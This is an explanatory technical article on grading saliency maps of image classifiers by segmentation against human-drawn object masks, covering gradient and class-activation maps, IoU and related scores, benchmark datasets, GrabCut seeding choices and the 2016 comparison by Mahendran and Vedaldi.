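# Evaluating saliency maps through image segmentation, and how such scores mislead

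## Saliency maps, object masks and the scores that compare them

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a value meant to show how much that pixel mattered to an image classifier's output. Researchers compute such maps to find out why a classifier labelled a photograph as it did. One way to grade a map uses image segmentation, the task of separating an object from its background. The tester turns the map into an outline of the object and measures how well it agrees with an outline that a person drew. The resulting score depends on many things besides the map. The test dates from the mid-2010s and is still used, for example in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026).

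### Classifiers and two kinds of map

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes the colour values of a photograph and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. In most of the work discussed here, the list is the 1,000 classes used in the yearly contest built on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. The classes include hen, briard (a sheepdog) and barbell. In training, the network gets only a label for the whole picture, such as "hen", and no information about where the hen is.

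Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived a map from the network's gradient. Suppose the score for "hen" were simply a weighted sum of pixel values. Then the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel counts. A deep network is no weighted sum, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the class score $S$ with respect to the pixel values. A colour pixel has three values (red, green, blue) and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute size:

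$$M_{ij} = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The map has the full resolution of the image, and two neighbouring pixels can get very different values. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, which is a narrower claim than "the classifier relied on this pixel".

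The class activation map of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, is much coarser. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where each of many units produces a small grid of activations, high wherever the unit's preferred pattern occurs. The networks in question add up each grid and form the class score as a weighted sum of the totals. Zhou and colleagues applied the same weights before the adding-up:

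$$M(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at grid position $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is that unit's weight for the class. Summed over the grid, the map gives back the class score, so each cell holds a share of it. The grid had 13×13 or 14×14 cells, depending on the network, and Zhou and colleagues stretched it to the size of the photograph. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide and high, one cell of a 14×14 grid covers a block of 16×16 pixels. The result is a smooth patch of brightness with no object edges in it, and often it does not cover the object. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, the maps for hen and briard light up the animal's head, and the map for barbell lights up the plates.

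Zhou's formula works only for networks that end in this averaging step. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes the restriction by computing the weights from gradients, but its maps are just as coarse (14×14 on two common networks). Selvaraju and colleagues also report that several fine-grained gradient methods produce nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

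### The test, step by step

An object mask is a binary image that marks each pixel as object or background. The ground-truth mask is the one that human annotators drew. To get from a saliency map to a score against that mask, the tester goes through a chain of steps:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and pick a class. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) takes the class that the classifier predicts, while *LeGrad* (2024) takes the correct one.
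2. Compute the saliency map for that class.
3. Turn the graded values into decisions. The simple way is a threshold, with every pixel above it counting as object. The other way is to choose seeds, a limited number of pixels that serve as examples of object or background, and to leave the rest open.
4. If there are seeds, hand them to a segmenter together with the photograph. GrabCut, the usual choice, fits colour models to object and background and finds the cheapest cut between them. With a plain threshold this step drops out.
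5. Compare the resulting mask with the ground-truth mask, and average the score over a few hundred or a few thousand photographs.

Simonyan and colleagues used most of this chain in 2013, taking seeds from the brightest and faintest parts of the gradient map, but they used the masks to draw boxes around objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi scored the masks themselves in 2016, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. Much of the later work on vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, skips the segmenter and thresholds the map directly. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, set the cut-off at each map's mean, while *LeGrad* fixes it at 0.5. Two papers can therefore run nominally the same benchmark on the same map and get different masks.

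The test is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Nobody has a ground truth for what a classifier used, because that would require already knowing how the network reached its answer. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) notes that the field has no consensus on metrics for saliency maps, and that some papers only show pictures and let the reader judge. Object masks are expensive to draw, but thousands are freely available because other researchers drew them years ago for other purposes.

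### The scores

Comparing a mask with the ground truth sorts the pixels into four groups. True positives (TP) are object in both masks and true negatives (TN) are background in both. False positives (FP) are background pixels that the mask marks as object, and false negatives (FN) are object pixels that it misses. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

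$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the right label. Precision is the share of the mask that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the mask covers. A mask of only the hen's head has perfect precision but poor recall, while a mask of the entire photograph has perfect recall but poor precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover together, so it drops both when a mask misses part of the object and when it includes background. Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin (2013) call IoU the de facto standard for segmentation.

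Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of which belong to an object, and there are three masks for it. The first marks every pixel as background. The second is partial and marks 16 pixels as object, 12 of them correctly, so TP = 12, FP = 4, FN = 8 and TN = 76. The third marks every pixel as object.

| Mask | Pixel accuracy | Precision | Recall | Object IoU | Background IoU | Mean of the two IoUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
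| All background | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Partial | 88% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 86% | 68% |
| All object | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The all-background mask marks none of the object but still gets 80% pixel accuracy, because 80% of the pixels are background. The partial mask covers more than half of the object, yet its pixel accuracy is only 8 points higher, while its object IoU is 50 points higher. The same thing happens with real images. *ImageNet Auto-Annotation with Segmentation Propagation* (Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari, 2014) shows one segmentation with 95% pixel accuracy and 21% IoU next to another with 94% and 60%, so the two scores rank the pair in opposite orders. The effect is worst for small objects.

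Kurek and colleagues write pixel accuracy as true positives divided by the number of pixels, which is correct only if background pixels labelled as background also count as true positives for their own class. *Seg4Diff* (2025) makes this explicit by summing over the classes. Code that counts only object pixels as true positives will give a perfect mask in the example a score of 20%.

The last two columns of the table matter whenever a paper reports "mean IoU". Guillaumin and colleagues compute IoU for the object only. Kurek and colleagues treat object and background as two classes, compute an IoU for each and average them:

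$$\text{mean IoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

Averaging IoU over object and background tends to give a higher score than object IoU alone, because the background is usually larger and easier to get right. The partial mask scores 50% on object IoU and 68% on the two-class average, while the empty mask rises from zero to 40%. A mean IoU of 55% is respectable if it refers to the object alone, but as a two-class average on images like this one, it is 15 points better than an empty mask.

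"Mean" can also refer to how a paper combines results across images. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) computes a score for each image and averages the scores. For photographs with several labelled concepts, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adds up each concept's intersections and unions over all images, divides the total intersection by the total union, and averages the results over concepts. Large objects dominate this kind of pooled score. Suppose a mask recovers 72 pixels of an 80-pixel object in one image and none of a 4-pixel object in another, with no false positives. The per-image scores are 90% and 0%, which average 45%, but the pooled IoU is 72/84, or 86%.

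Some scores avoid the threshold. *What You See is What You Classify* applies IoU directly to graded maps, taking the smaller of the map value and the ground truth at each pixel for the intersection and the larger for the union. It also scores constant maps of 0, 0.5 and 1 as baselines that contain no information about the image. Average precision, which is more common, ranks the pixels by saliency and measures the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the cut-off is lowered. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) uses average precision for Grad-CAM maps, alongside IoU at a chosen threshold.

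### The photographs

The most common set is ImageNet-Segmentation, which Guillaumin and colleagues originally made to check a program that had automatically segmented about 500,000 photographs from ImageNet's animal and instrument branches. They took 10 random images from each of 446 classes and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to outline the objects by hand. They discarded 184 images that lacked a good annotation, which left 4,276 images from 445 classes, with 6,225 masks. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this version in 2016, and so do the recent papers, though some trim it; *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, for example, keeps 3,535 of the images. A typical image has one main object, and the mask separates it from everything else but doesn't identify what the object is.

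*Deep Integrated Explanations* and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* both describe the set as part of the validation images of the 1,000-class contest. Mahendran and Vedaldi counted only 215 of the set's 445 classes among the 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The classifier has no score for the other 230, so for images of those classes the tester has to draw the map for another class, normally the highest-scoring one.

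Pascal VOC, a series of contests that ran until 2012, has busier pictures. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, describe photographs from Flickr with 20 everyday classes: vehicles, household things such as chairs and bottles, animals, and people. Everything else counts as background. An image often contains several objects of different classes. Trained annotators drew the masks and a different annotator checked each image. The checking eventually took about half of the annotators' time. A summary in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010) lists varied object sizes and positions and no systematic bias towards centred objects. This matters for any test in which guessing the middle of the picture might score well. Saliency papers mostly use the 1,449 validation images from 2012.

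A VOC photograph of a cat and a dog can reveal that a method produces the same map for both classes, but only if the tester scores each class's map against that class's own mask. *What You See is What You Classify* merges the masks of all the classes present into one, so its score doesn't penalize a map that confuses the cat with the dog.

The Caltech-UCSD Birds set (CUB) is narrower, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most of them North American. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. The first edition, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, describes its outlines as rough, which makes a score difference of a point or two less reliable. Caltech warns on its page for the larger edition that the images overlap with ImageNet, so the training data of a network trained on ImageNet may include some of the test photographs.

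### Where the object is, and what the classifier used

Readers may take a score from any of these sets as a measure of how well a map shows where the object is or what the classifier used. The score can be taken more or less at face value for location, since a higher object IoU means that the map, together with the threshold or segmenter behind it, gives a better outline. What the classifier used is a matter of faithfulness, which Kurek and colleagues define as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. The annotators drew the outlines without knowing anything about any classifier, so the outlines contain no information about that process. If a network recognises boats largely by the water around them, a faithful map is bright on the water and scores badly against the outline of the boat. If it needs only the head to recognise a hen, a faithful map leaves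 out the body and loses recall. *LeGrad* presents the test as a measure of "spatial fidelity", which is nearer to the question of where the object is. *Deep Integrated Explanations* says outright that better segmentation does not necessarily mean better explanation, and includes the test for comparison with earlier work.

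## Turning a saliency map into a mask with GrabCut

Between the saliency map and the object mask, the tester makes several choices that can change the score although the map stays the same.

### The 2013 procedure

Simonyan and colleagues turned their gradient maps into masks as follows:

1. Take the pixels whose saliency lies above the 95% quantile, which means the top 5% of the image, and fit a colour model to them. This is the foreground model.
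2. Fit a background model to the pixels below the 30% quantile.
3. Run a graph cut, which uses the two models to label every pixel. That includes the 65% of pixels in the middle, whose colours went into neither model.
4. Keep the largest connected region of foreground pixels as the object mask and drop the rest.

They didn't simply threshold the map because it may cover only the most discriminative part of the object. If the network recognises a hen by its head, a threshold gives a mask of the head. With colour models, a body of the same brown as the head can join the mask even where the map is dark. This only works as far as the colours match. If the head is red and the body white, the top 5% may contain no white, so the body fits the foreground model badly.

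Simonyan and colleagues tried the procedure in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC-2013). An entry could name five classes per photograph, each with a box, and the photograph counted as an error if none of the five had both the right class and a well-placed box. The team made a mask for each of its network's five highest-scoring classes and drew a box around each mask. The network had learned from class labels alone, and its error was 46.4%. The winner used full supervision and had an error of 29.9%. The team's own fully supervised entry from the year before had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

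Part of the 46.4% error comes from misclassification rather than from the maps. The paper's network missed the right class with all five guesses on 17.7% of the validation images. If it did about as well on the test images, misplaced boxes account for about 29 points. Boxes are also a loose check on masks because they depend only on a mask's extent. A ragged mask can still give the right box, while a single stray spur can make the box wrong even if the rest of the mask is good.

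Keeping only the largest region makes sense if each guess needs one box, but in a mask test it can lower the score substantially. Suppose a photograph shows two hens of equal size standing apart, the ground-truth mask includes both, and the graph cut finds both perfectly. Step 4 then removes one hen from the mask, and the object IoU falls from 100% to 50%.

### Graph cuts

Boykov and Jolly (2001), in *Interactive Graph Cuts*, developed the graph cut for photo editing and medical images. A user marks a few pixels as object and a few as background, and the program labels the rest. Every possible labelling $A$ of the image has a cost:

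$$E(A) = \lambda R(A) + B(A)$$

$R(A)$ adds up a penalty for each pixel, depending on how badly its grey value fits its label. $B(A)$ adds up a penalty for each pair of neighbouring pixels with different labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For $R$, Boykov and Jolly make one histogram of grey values from the object seeds and one from the background seeds, and use the negative logarithm of the frequencies as the penalty. If 20% of the object seeds but only 1% of the background seeds have the same grey value as a pixel, labelling that pixel as object adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$ to $R$, and labelling it as background adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The penalty in $B$ is large for two neighbours that look alike and close to zero for two that look very different, so outlines with a low total penalty run along edges in the picture.

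An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. Boykov and Jolly use a graph to find the one with the lowest total penalty. Each pixel is a node linked to its eight neighbours, to an "object" node and to a "background" node. The link to the object node has a weight equal to the penalty for labelling the pixel as background, because cutting that link gives the pixel that label. A cut removes enough links to separate the object node from the background node. The cut with the lowest total weight corresponds to the labelling with the lowest penalty, and known algorithms find it exactly and fast.

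In this scheme, seeds both fill the histograms and constrain the result. The link between an object seed and the object node has a greater weight than all the links to the seed's neighbours combined, so the minimum cut never severs it. Seeds fixed in this way are called hard seeds.

Boykov and Jolly report that their method is quite stable and normally gives the same result wherever the seeds lie inside the object. Photo editors need this stability, but it is a drawback when testing saliency maps, because a map that seeds the hen's head and a map that seeds its tail may produce the same mask and get the same score.

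### GrabCut's energy

Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake (2004), in *GrabCut*, adapted the method to colour and made it repeat itself. Histograms are impractical for colour, since there are nearly 17 million possible RGB colours and only some thousands of seeds to fill the bins. Rother and colleagues instead describe the colours of each side by a Gaussian mixture, usually of five clusters, each with its own mean and spread. A white hen with a red comb can then have a white cluster and a red one, where a single average would be a pink that occurs nowhere on the bird. The cost of a labelling, which they call its energy, is

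$$E = \sum_n D(\alpha_n, k_n, z_n) \; + \; \gamma \sum_{(m,n) \in C} [\alpha_m \neq \alpha_n] \, e^{-\beta \lVert z_m - z_n \rVert^2}$$

and the colour term for one pixel is

$$D(\alpha, k, z) = -\log \pi + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{2} (z-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

where $\pi$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ belong to cluster $k$ of the mixture for label $\alpha$. The symbols mean:

- $z_n$ is the colour of pixel $n$, as three numbers for red, green and blue.
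- $\alpha_n$ is its label, 1 for object and 0 for background.
- $k_n$ is the cluster to which the pixel belongs, out of the five for its label.
- $\pi$ is the share of the mixture that this cluster makes up, $\mu$ is the cluster's mean colour, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which describes how widely the colours scatter around the mean.
- $C$ is the set of neighbouring pairs of pixels, diagonal pairs included. The square bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree.
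- $\gamma$ is the weight of the neighbour penalty. Rother and colleagues set it to 50 after tuning it against ground truth for 15 images.
- $\beta$ is 1 divided by twice the average squared colour difference between neighbours in the image. In a low-contrast photograph $\beta$ is larger, so a smaller colour step is enough to count as an edge.

### One pixel by hand

Take a pixel at the edge of a brown hen's wing, with colour (120, 100, 80). The closest foreground cluster has mean (160, 100, 80). The closest background cluster is bare earth with mean (100, 100, 80). To keep the sum short, let both clusters have the same share of their mixture and a standard deviation of 20 in each channel. The parts of $D$ with $\pi$ and $\det \Sigma$ are then equal for both labels and drop out of the comparison. What remains is the squared distance to the mean, divided by $2 \times 20^2 = 800$:

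- as object, $40^2 / 800 = 2.0$
- as background, $20^2 / 800 = 0.5$

On colour alone, the pixel would be background.

For the neighbour term, let the average squared difference between neighbours be 500, so that $\beta = 0.001$, and ignore the diagonals. The pixels above, below and to the left are wing, with the label "object", and differ from our pixel by 10 in one channel. Disagreeing with any of them costs $50 \, e^{-0.001 \times 100} = 45.2$. The pixel to the right is grass, with the label "background", and differs by 50 in two channels. Disagreeing with it costs $50 \, e^{-0.001 \times 5000} = 0.34$. The totals are:

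- as object, $2.0 + 0.34 = 2.34$
- as background, $0.5 + 3 \times 45.2 = 136.1$

So the pixel is labelled object by a wide margin, even though its colour alone favours background. The real algorithm minimises the same sum, but it works out all the labels at once because it has no neighbours with known labels to start from.

The neighbour penalties are so large that a pixel's own colour rarely determines its label, but colour does matter for whole patches. Suppose switching a patch of 10 by 10 pixels to the other label would lower its colour penalty by 1.5 per pixel, or 150 in total. The patch's outline crosses 40 links, again without diagonals. If the outline runs through even colour, cutting those links adds a penalty of about 1,810, so the patch keeps its label. If it runs along strong edges, the added penalty is about 13 and the patch switches. The shape of the final mask therefore comes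 mostly from edges in the photograph, so a blurry saliency map can produce a crisp mask. The map mainly affects which side of an edge becomes object.

### Repeating the cut

GrabCut repeats three steps, whereas Boykov and Jolly run the graph cut only once. It assigns each pixel to the best-fitting cluster for its current label, refits the clusters to the pixels now in them, and runs the graph cut with the new clusters. None of these steps can raise the energy, so the process converges. Rother and colleagues show this happening over 12 rounds on a photograph of a llama.

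In the original program, the user only drags a rectangle around the object. Everything outside the rectangle is fixed as background, while everything inside starts as foreground, though later rounds can relabel it as background. This spares the user a lot of brushwork, but the result depends on the starting labels. A single graph cut finds the best labelling for fixed colour models, but GrabCut also changes the colour models and guarantees only a local minimum.

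GrabCut's result can depend a great deal on the region it starts from. *LooseCut* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) enlarged the starting rectangles step by step on three sets of photographs, up to a 600% increase in area. A looser rectangle contains more background, and all of it goes into the first foreground model. GrabCut's results got worse as the rectangles grew, and so did those of the other methods tested. A saliency map that extends far beyond the object causes much the same problem if the tester marks all of the bright area as provisional foreground.

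Most people run GrabCut through OpenCV, a free image-processing library. According to OpenCV's *Image Segmentation* reference page, the caller sets the number of rounds. Mbed's *grabcut.cpp*, a copy of an older version of the source code on a developers' site, runs that many rounds without testing for convergence. A paper that reports using GrabCut without giving this number omits a setting that can change the masks. More rounds also weaken the map's influence, because each round refits the colour models to the previous round's mask. Simonyan and colleagues used Boykov and Jolly's graph cut with Gaussian mixtures and describe no repetition, so their procedure keeps the colour models first fitted from the map.

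### How many pixels each rule seeds

With quantiles, every map has the same number of seeds. In a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,509 pixels and the bottom 30% about 15,053. The other common rule uses fixed cut-offs, so the number of seeds depends on the map. *Learning with Difference Attention for Visually Grounded Self-supervised Representations* (Agarwal, Karanam and Srinivasan, 2023) labels pixels above 0.7 as definitely foreground and pixels below 0.1 as definitely background.

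In *Robust Seed Mask Generation for Interactive Image Segmentation*, Amrehn, Steidl and colleagues (2017) use a mixture of the two for liver tumours in medical scans. They compute saliency from the scan alone, without a classifier, but the seeding problem is the same. They take the top 10% of the values and apply Otsu's method, which finds the cut-off that best splits a set of numbers into a high group and a low group. The high group becomes the object seeds. For background seeds, they suggest pixels along the image border, assuming that the object lies entirely inside the image. This assumption is often false for photographs, where the frame may cut off part of the object, such as a horse's legs.

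Two simple maps show how much the rules differ. The peaked map is 1 at the centre of the image, falls linearly to 0 at 40 pixels from the centre, and is 0 beyond that. The flat map is also 1 at the centre but falls only to 0.5, at the corners. The counts below are areas of circles, so counts on a real pixel grid will differ slightly. The count for the border seeds assumes a frame one pixel wide.

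| Seeding rule | Peaked map, object seeds | Peaked map, background seeds | Flat map, object seeds | Flat map, background seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% and bottom 30% | 2,509 | 0 or 45,149 | 2,509 | 15,053 |
| Above 0.7 and below 0.1 | 452 | 46,104 | 28,374 | 0 |
| The same, after stretching the values to run from 0 to 1 | 452 | 46,104 | 7,093 | about 1,040 |
| Otsu's method in the top 10%, and the image border | about 1,920 | 892 | about 1,920 | 892 |

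The odd entry in the first row comes from ties. About 90% of the peaked map is exactly 0, so its 30% quantile is also 0. Selecting pixels below that quantile gives no background seeds, while selecting pixels at or below it gives all 45,149 zeros. This problem is rare in raw gradient maps, where few values are exactly equal, but common in maps that set negative values to zero, such as Grad-CAM and Agarwal's maps.

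With fixed cut-offs, the flat map gets 63 times as many object seeds as the peaked one and no background seeds. OpenCV stops with an error if either colour model has no pixels to fit. A tester who skips the images that fail this way will average the scores of different maps over different sets of images.

Quantiles avoid this, but the top 5% of pixels always become object seeds, even if the map is pure noise and regardless of the object's size. If the object covers 1,000 pixels, at least 1,509 of the 2,509 object seeds lie on the background, however good the map is.

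### Hard seeds and seeds that only fit colours

OpenCV's tutorial lists four labels for pixels in the mask passed to GrabCut: background, foreground, probable background and probable foreground. The first two make a pixel a hard seed, which means GrabCut can't change its label. In Mbed's copy of the code, the link between a hard seed and its assigned foreground or background has a weight of 450. A pixel's links to its eight neighbours add up to at most 341 (four at 50 and four diagonal ones at 35), so they can never outweigh it. The probable labels are only a starting point, and GrabCut can change them.

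Hard seeds limit the IoU a map can reach. Suppose the object is a square of 100 by 100 pixels in the middle of the image, and Agarwal's cut-offs are applied to the peaked map. The hard background covers everything more than 36 pixels from the centre, which leaves 4,072 pixels that can become object. Even if all of them do, the IoU is only 4,072/10,000, or 41%. The map found the middle of the object correctly, but the rule fixes pixels that are dark in the map as background, so GrabCut can't use colour to extend the mask outwards, which was Simonyan's reason for using colour. The flat map has 28,374 hard object seeds, which cover the whole square and a wide margin around it, so its IoU can't exceed 10,000/28,374, or 35%. Rescaling the flat map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the cut-offs puts all 7,093 object seeds inside the square, and the hard seeds then no longer limit the IoU.

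Amrehn and colleagues likewise note that in interactive segmentation, a wrong seed may put the true mask out of reach no matter how many correct seeds the user adds. They therefore remove the outer layer of each group of seeds, because mistakes near the object's border are the hardest to spot. Even when nearly all the seeds are correct, the segmenter can still make large errors. On 28 scans, their best pipeline mislabelled only 0.088% of its seeds, but the masks it produced before any user input had a median Dice score of 68%, equivalent to an IoU of about 52%. (Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas.)

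Seeds that are used only to fit colour models impose no such ceiling, because any pixel can still take either label. But the map's information about location is lost. If a fence at the edge of the photograph is the same brown as the hen, the graph cut may label it as object even though the map is dark there. Keeping only the largest region removes the fence unless it touches the hen or is bigger. Rother and colleagues mention a variant that fixes only the foreground labels. This suits saliency maps rather well, since the bright pixels stay labelled as object while the dark ones can still take either label.

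Simonyan's rule does not translate directly into an OpenCV call. In Mbed's copy of the code, every pixel goes into one of the two colour models, including the merely probable ones, and each round refits both. There is no label for pixels that should stay out of both. The 32,614 pixels between the two quantiles have to start as either probable foreground or probable background, and with an object of 10,000 pixels the choice matters:

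- As probable foreground, they bring the first foreground model to 35,123 pixels, of which at least 71% are really background. This is the loose rectangle of Yu and colleagues again.
- As probable background, they bring the first background model to 47,667 pixels, of which at most 21% are really object.

The second option is clearly safer for an object of this size, but the first is safer for one that fills most of the frame. A tester who wants to follow Simonyan's rule exactly has to fit the colour models in separate code.

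Agarwal and colleagues don't state which label they gave to pixels between 0.1 and 0.7, but their experiment is still useful because they scored the same kind of map with and without GrabCut. They compared networks that learn from unlabeled photographs, using scenes from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Their maps show which image regions account for the change in a network's output when the tester masks out the main object.

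| Network | Mean IoU, threshold at 0.5 | Mean IoU, GrabCut |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's own | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| MoCo | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| SimSiam | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| CAST | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If both columns use the same ground truth, which the paper leaves somewhat unclear, GrabCut raised MoCo's score by 0.07 but that of Agarwal's own network by only 0.04, so the gap between them shrank from 0.11 to 0.08. CAST gained almost nothing, possibly because its maps put many hard seeds in the wrong place, though Agarwal and colleagues report no error rate for the seeds. With newer segmenters such as Segment Anything, which take points or boxes as prompts, the evaluator still has to choose where to place them.

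### Choices before seeding

Before the tester picks seeds, the map goes through several operations that papers often mention only briefly. Each can lead to bad seeds in a different way.

A derivative can be negative, which means that raising the pixel's value lowers the class score. In a gradient map, a negative value is still a sign of influence, and Simonyan and colleagues keep only the magnitude. Keeping the signs is especially harmful under the quantile rule. The strongest negative values tend to lie on the object, next to the strongest positive ones, so the bottom 30% includes object pixels, and GrabCut uses them to build its background colour model. Object and background seeds then appear mixed together on the hen when the tester draws them over the photograph, and the two colour models come out nearly alike.

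For class activation maps and related methods, taking the magnitude is a mistake, because a negative value marks a region that counts against the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog may well be negative on the map for "cat", and taking the magnitude makes it bright. A bright second object that should be dark is a symptom of this mistake. Agarwal's maps, like Grad-CAM, set negative values to zero instead.

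The tester must also combine a colour pixel's three derivatives into one number. Suppose one pixel has derivatives 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, and another has 0.3 in all three channels. Simonyan's rule takes the largest magnitude, so the first pixel scores 0.6 and the second 0.3. Adding the derivatives gives 0 and 0.9, which reverses the order. Addition gives low scores to pixels where the network responds to a contrast between colours, such as red against green, and high scores to pixels where it responds to overall brightness. This leaves dark holes in the map on strongly coloured parts of the object, which fill in when the tester switches to magnitudes.

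Resizing matters most for coarse maps. If the tester enlarges a 14×14 map to 224×224 pixels by copying values, all 256 pixels from one cell are tied, so a quantile rule must include or exclude whole blocks, and the seeds have square corners. Smooth interpolation avoids the blocks but adds intermediate values that the network never computed, which is harmless if the tester only needs seeds.

A worse error is to stretch the map over the wrong area. Many classifiers shrink a photograph to 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224, so the map describes only the crop. Stretching it over all 256 pixels makes it a seventh too large. Seeds near the centre hardly move, but seeds at the edge are off by 16 pixels. OpenCV checks that the mask and image are the same size, which they are after stretching, so the check doesn't catch the error. The signs of this error are that seeds shift outwards and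 that scores drop more for objects near the edge than for central ones.

Simonyan and colleagues also averaged maps from ten crops and mirror images of each photograph when they made the maps for display. This smooths out some of the noise in a gradient map. The tester has to flip the mirrored maps back and put each crop in its place before averaging, or the average shows a faint second object on the opposite side.

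Normalisation rescales the values to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. It does not affect quantile seeds, because it preserves the order of the pixels, but fixed cut-offs are very sensitive to it, as the two rows for 0.7 and 0.1 in the seed table show. Gradient maps are especially at risk, because a single pixel can have a far higher value than all the others. If it is more than ten times as high, dividing by the maximum pushes every other pixel below 0.1, which leaves one object seed, 50,175 background seeds and a nearly empty mask. Stretching every map to the full range also gives a map with hardly any signal the same contrast as a strong one, so noise produces hard seeds.

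Sharpening a map has the same effect. In training, Agarwal and colleagues pass their maps through the function $1/(1+e^{-16(M-0.5)})$, which pushes high values towards 1 and low ones towards 0. If a tester applied it before seeding, the cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.1 would correspond to 0.55 and 0.36 on the original scale. The peaked map would get about 1,000 object seeds instead of 452, even though the ranking of its pixels would stay the same.

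OpenCV's GrabCut function expects a photograph in ordinary 8-bit colours, from 0 to 255, but classifiers usually take rescaled values, often between about −2 and 3. If the tester converts those values straight to whole numbers, only a handful of colours remain, and GrabCut has almost no colour information to separate object from background. The masks then look equally bad for every saliency method, and the tester can easily mistake this for a finding about the methods.

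Drawing the seeds over the photograph reveals most of these faults, and counting the seeds in each image usually reveals the rest, so both checks are worth doing before computing any scores. The drawing also shows whether the seeds lie inside the object or along its edges, where its colours mix with the background's. This mixing is one reason GrabCut may favour diffuse maps.

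## The 2016 comparison of three saliency methods and a Gaussian blob

The claim that GrabCut favours diffuse maps comes from an experiment that Mahendran and Vedaldi presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2016. They ran GrabCut on the maps of three saliency methods and on a fixed Gaussian blob that depended on neither the photograph nor the classifier. A method with fuzzy maps scored about as well as one with much sharper maps, and the blob reached 81% of the best method's IoU.

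### Three ways to send a signal back to the pixels

Each method first runs the classifier forwards on the photograph and then sends a signal back from the output, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the rectified linear units (ReLUs) that follow most layers. On the way forward, a ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Let $x$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $\hat{y}$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. Each method passes on a different quantity:

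- SaliNet passes on $\hat{y}$ if $x$ was positive, and otherwise zero.
- DeConvNet passes on $\hat{y}$ if $\hat{y}$ itself is positive, whatever $x$ was.
- DeSaliNet passes on $\hat{y}$ only if both are positive.

Four units with made-up numbers show the difference:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $x$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Returning signal $\hat{y}$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
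| SaliNet passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| DeConvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeSaliNet passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SaliNet's rule is ordinary backpropagation, so its map is the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues under a new name. It is the only one of the three maps with a plain meaning, as a derivative of the class score. Zeiler and Fergus had devised DeConvNet earlier to show what units inside a network respond to. DeSaliNet combines the SaliNet and DeConvNet rules and is better known as guided backpropagation, the name used in *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mahendran, 2018).

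SaliNet produces a blurry patch roughly over the object. DeConvNet recovers edges across nearly the whole photograph, including the background, while DeSaliNet produces crisp edges and suppresses most of the background. Mahendran and Vedaldi traced these traits to the rules by building eight variants and comparing their output for a picture of a trilobite. Edges appeared only in the variants that drop negative signals on the backward pass. From other examples, they conclude that a method must use the record of which units had a positive input on the forward pass to be selective for the object, and DeConvNet ignores that record.

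### How the test was run

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, and the deeper VGG-16 on the 4,276 ImageNet photographs with masks from Guillaumin and colleagues. They applied the networks to whole photographs instead of resizing them to the usual input size, so the saliency maps cover the full picture. They sent the signal back from the highest-scoring class, then combined the colour channels and seeded GrabCut as Simonyan and colleagues had. They don't restate the quantiles, and they don't report the number of rounds or the seeds' labels.

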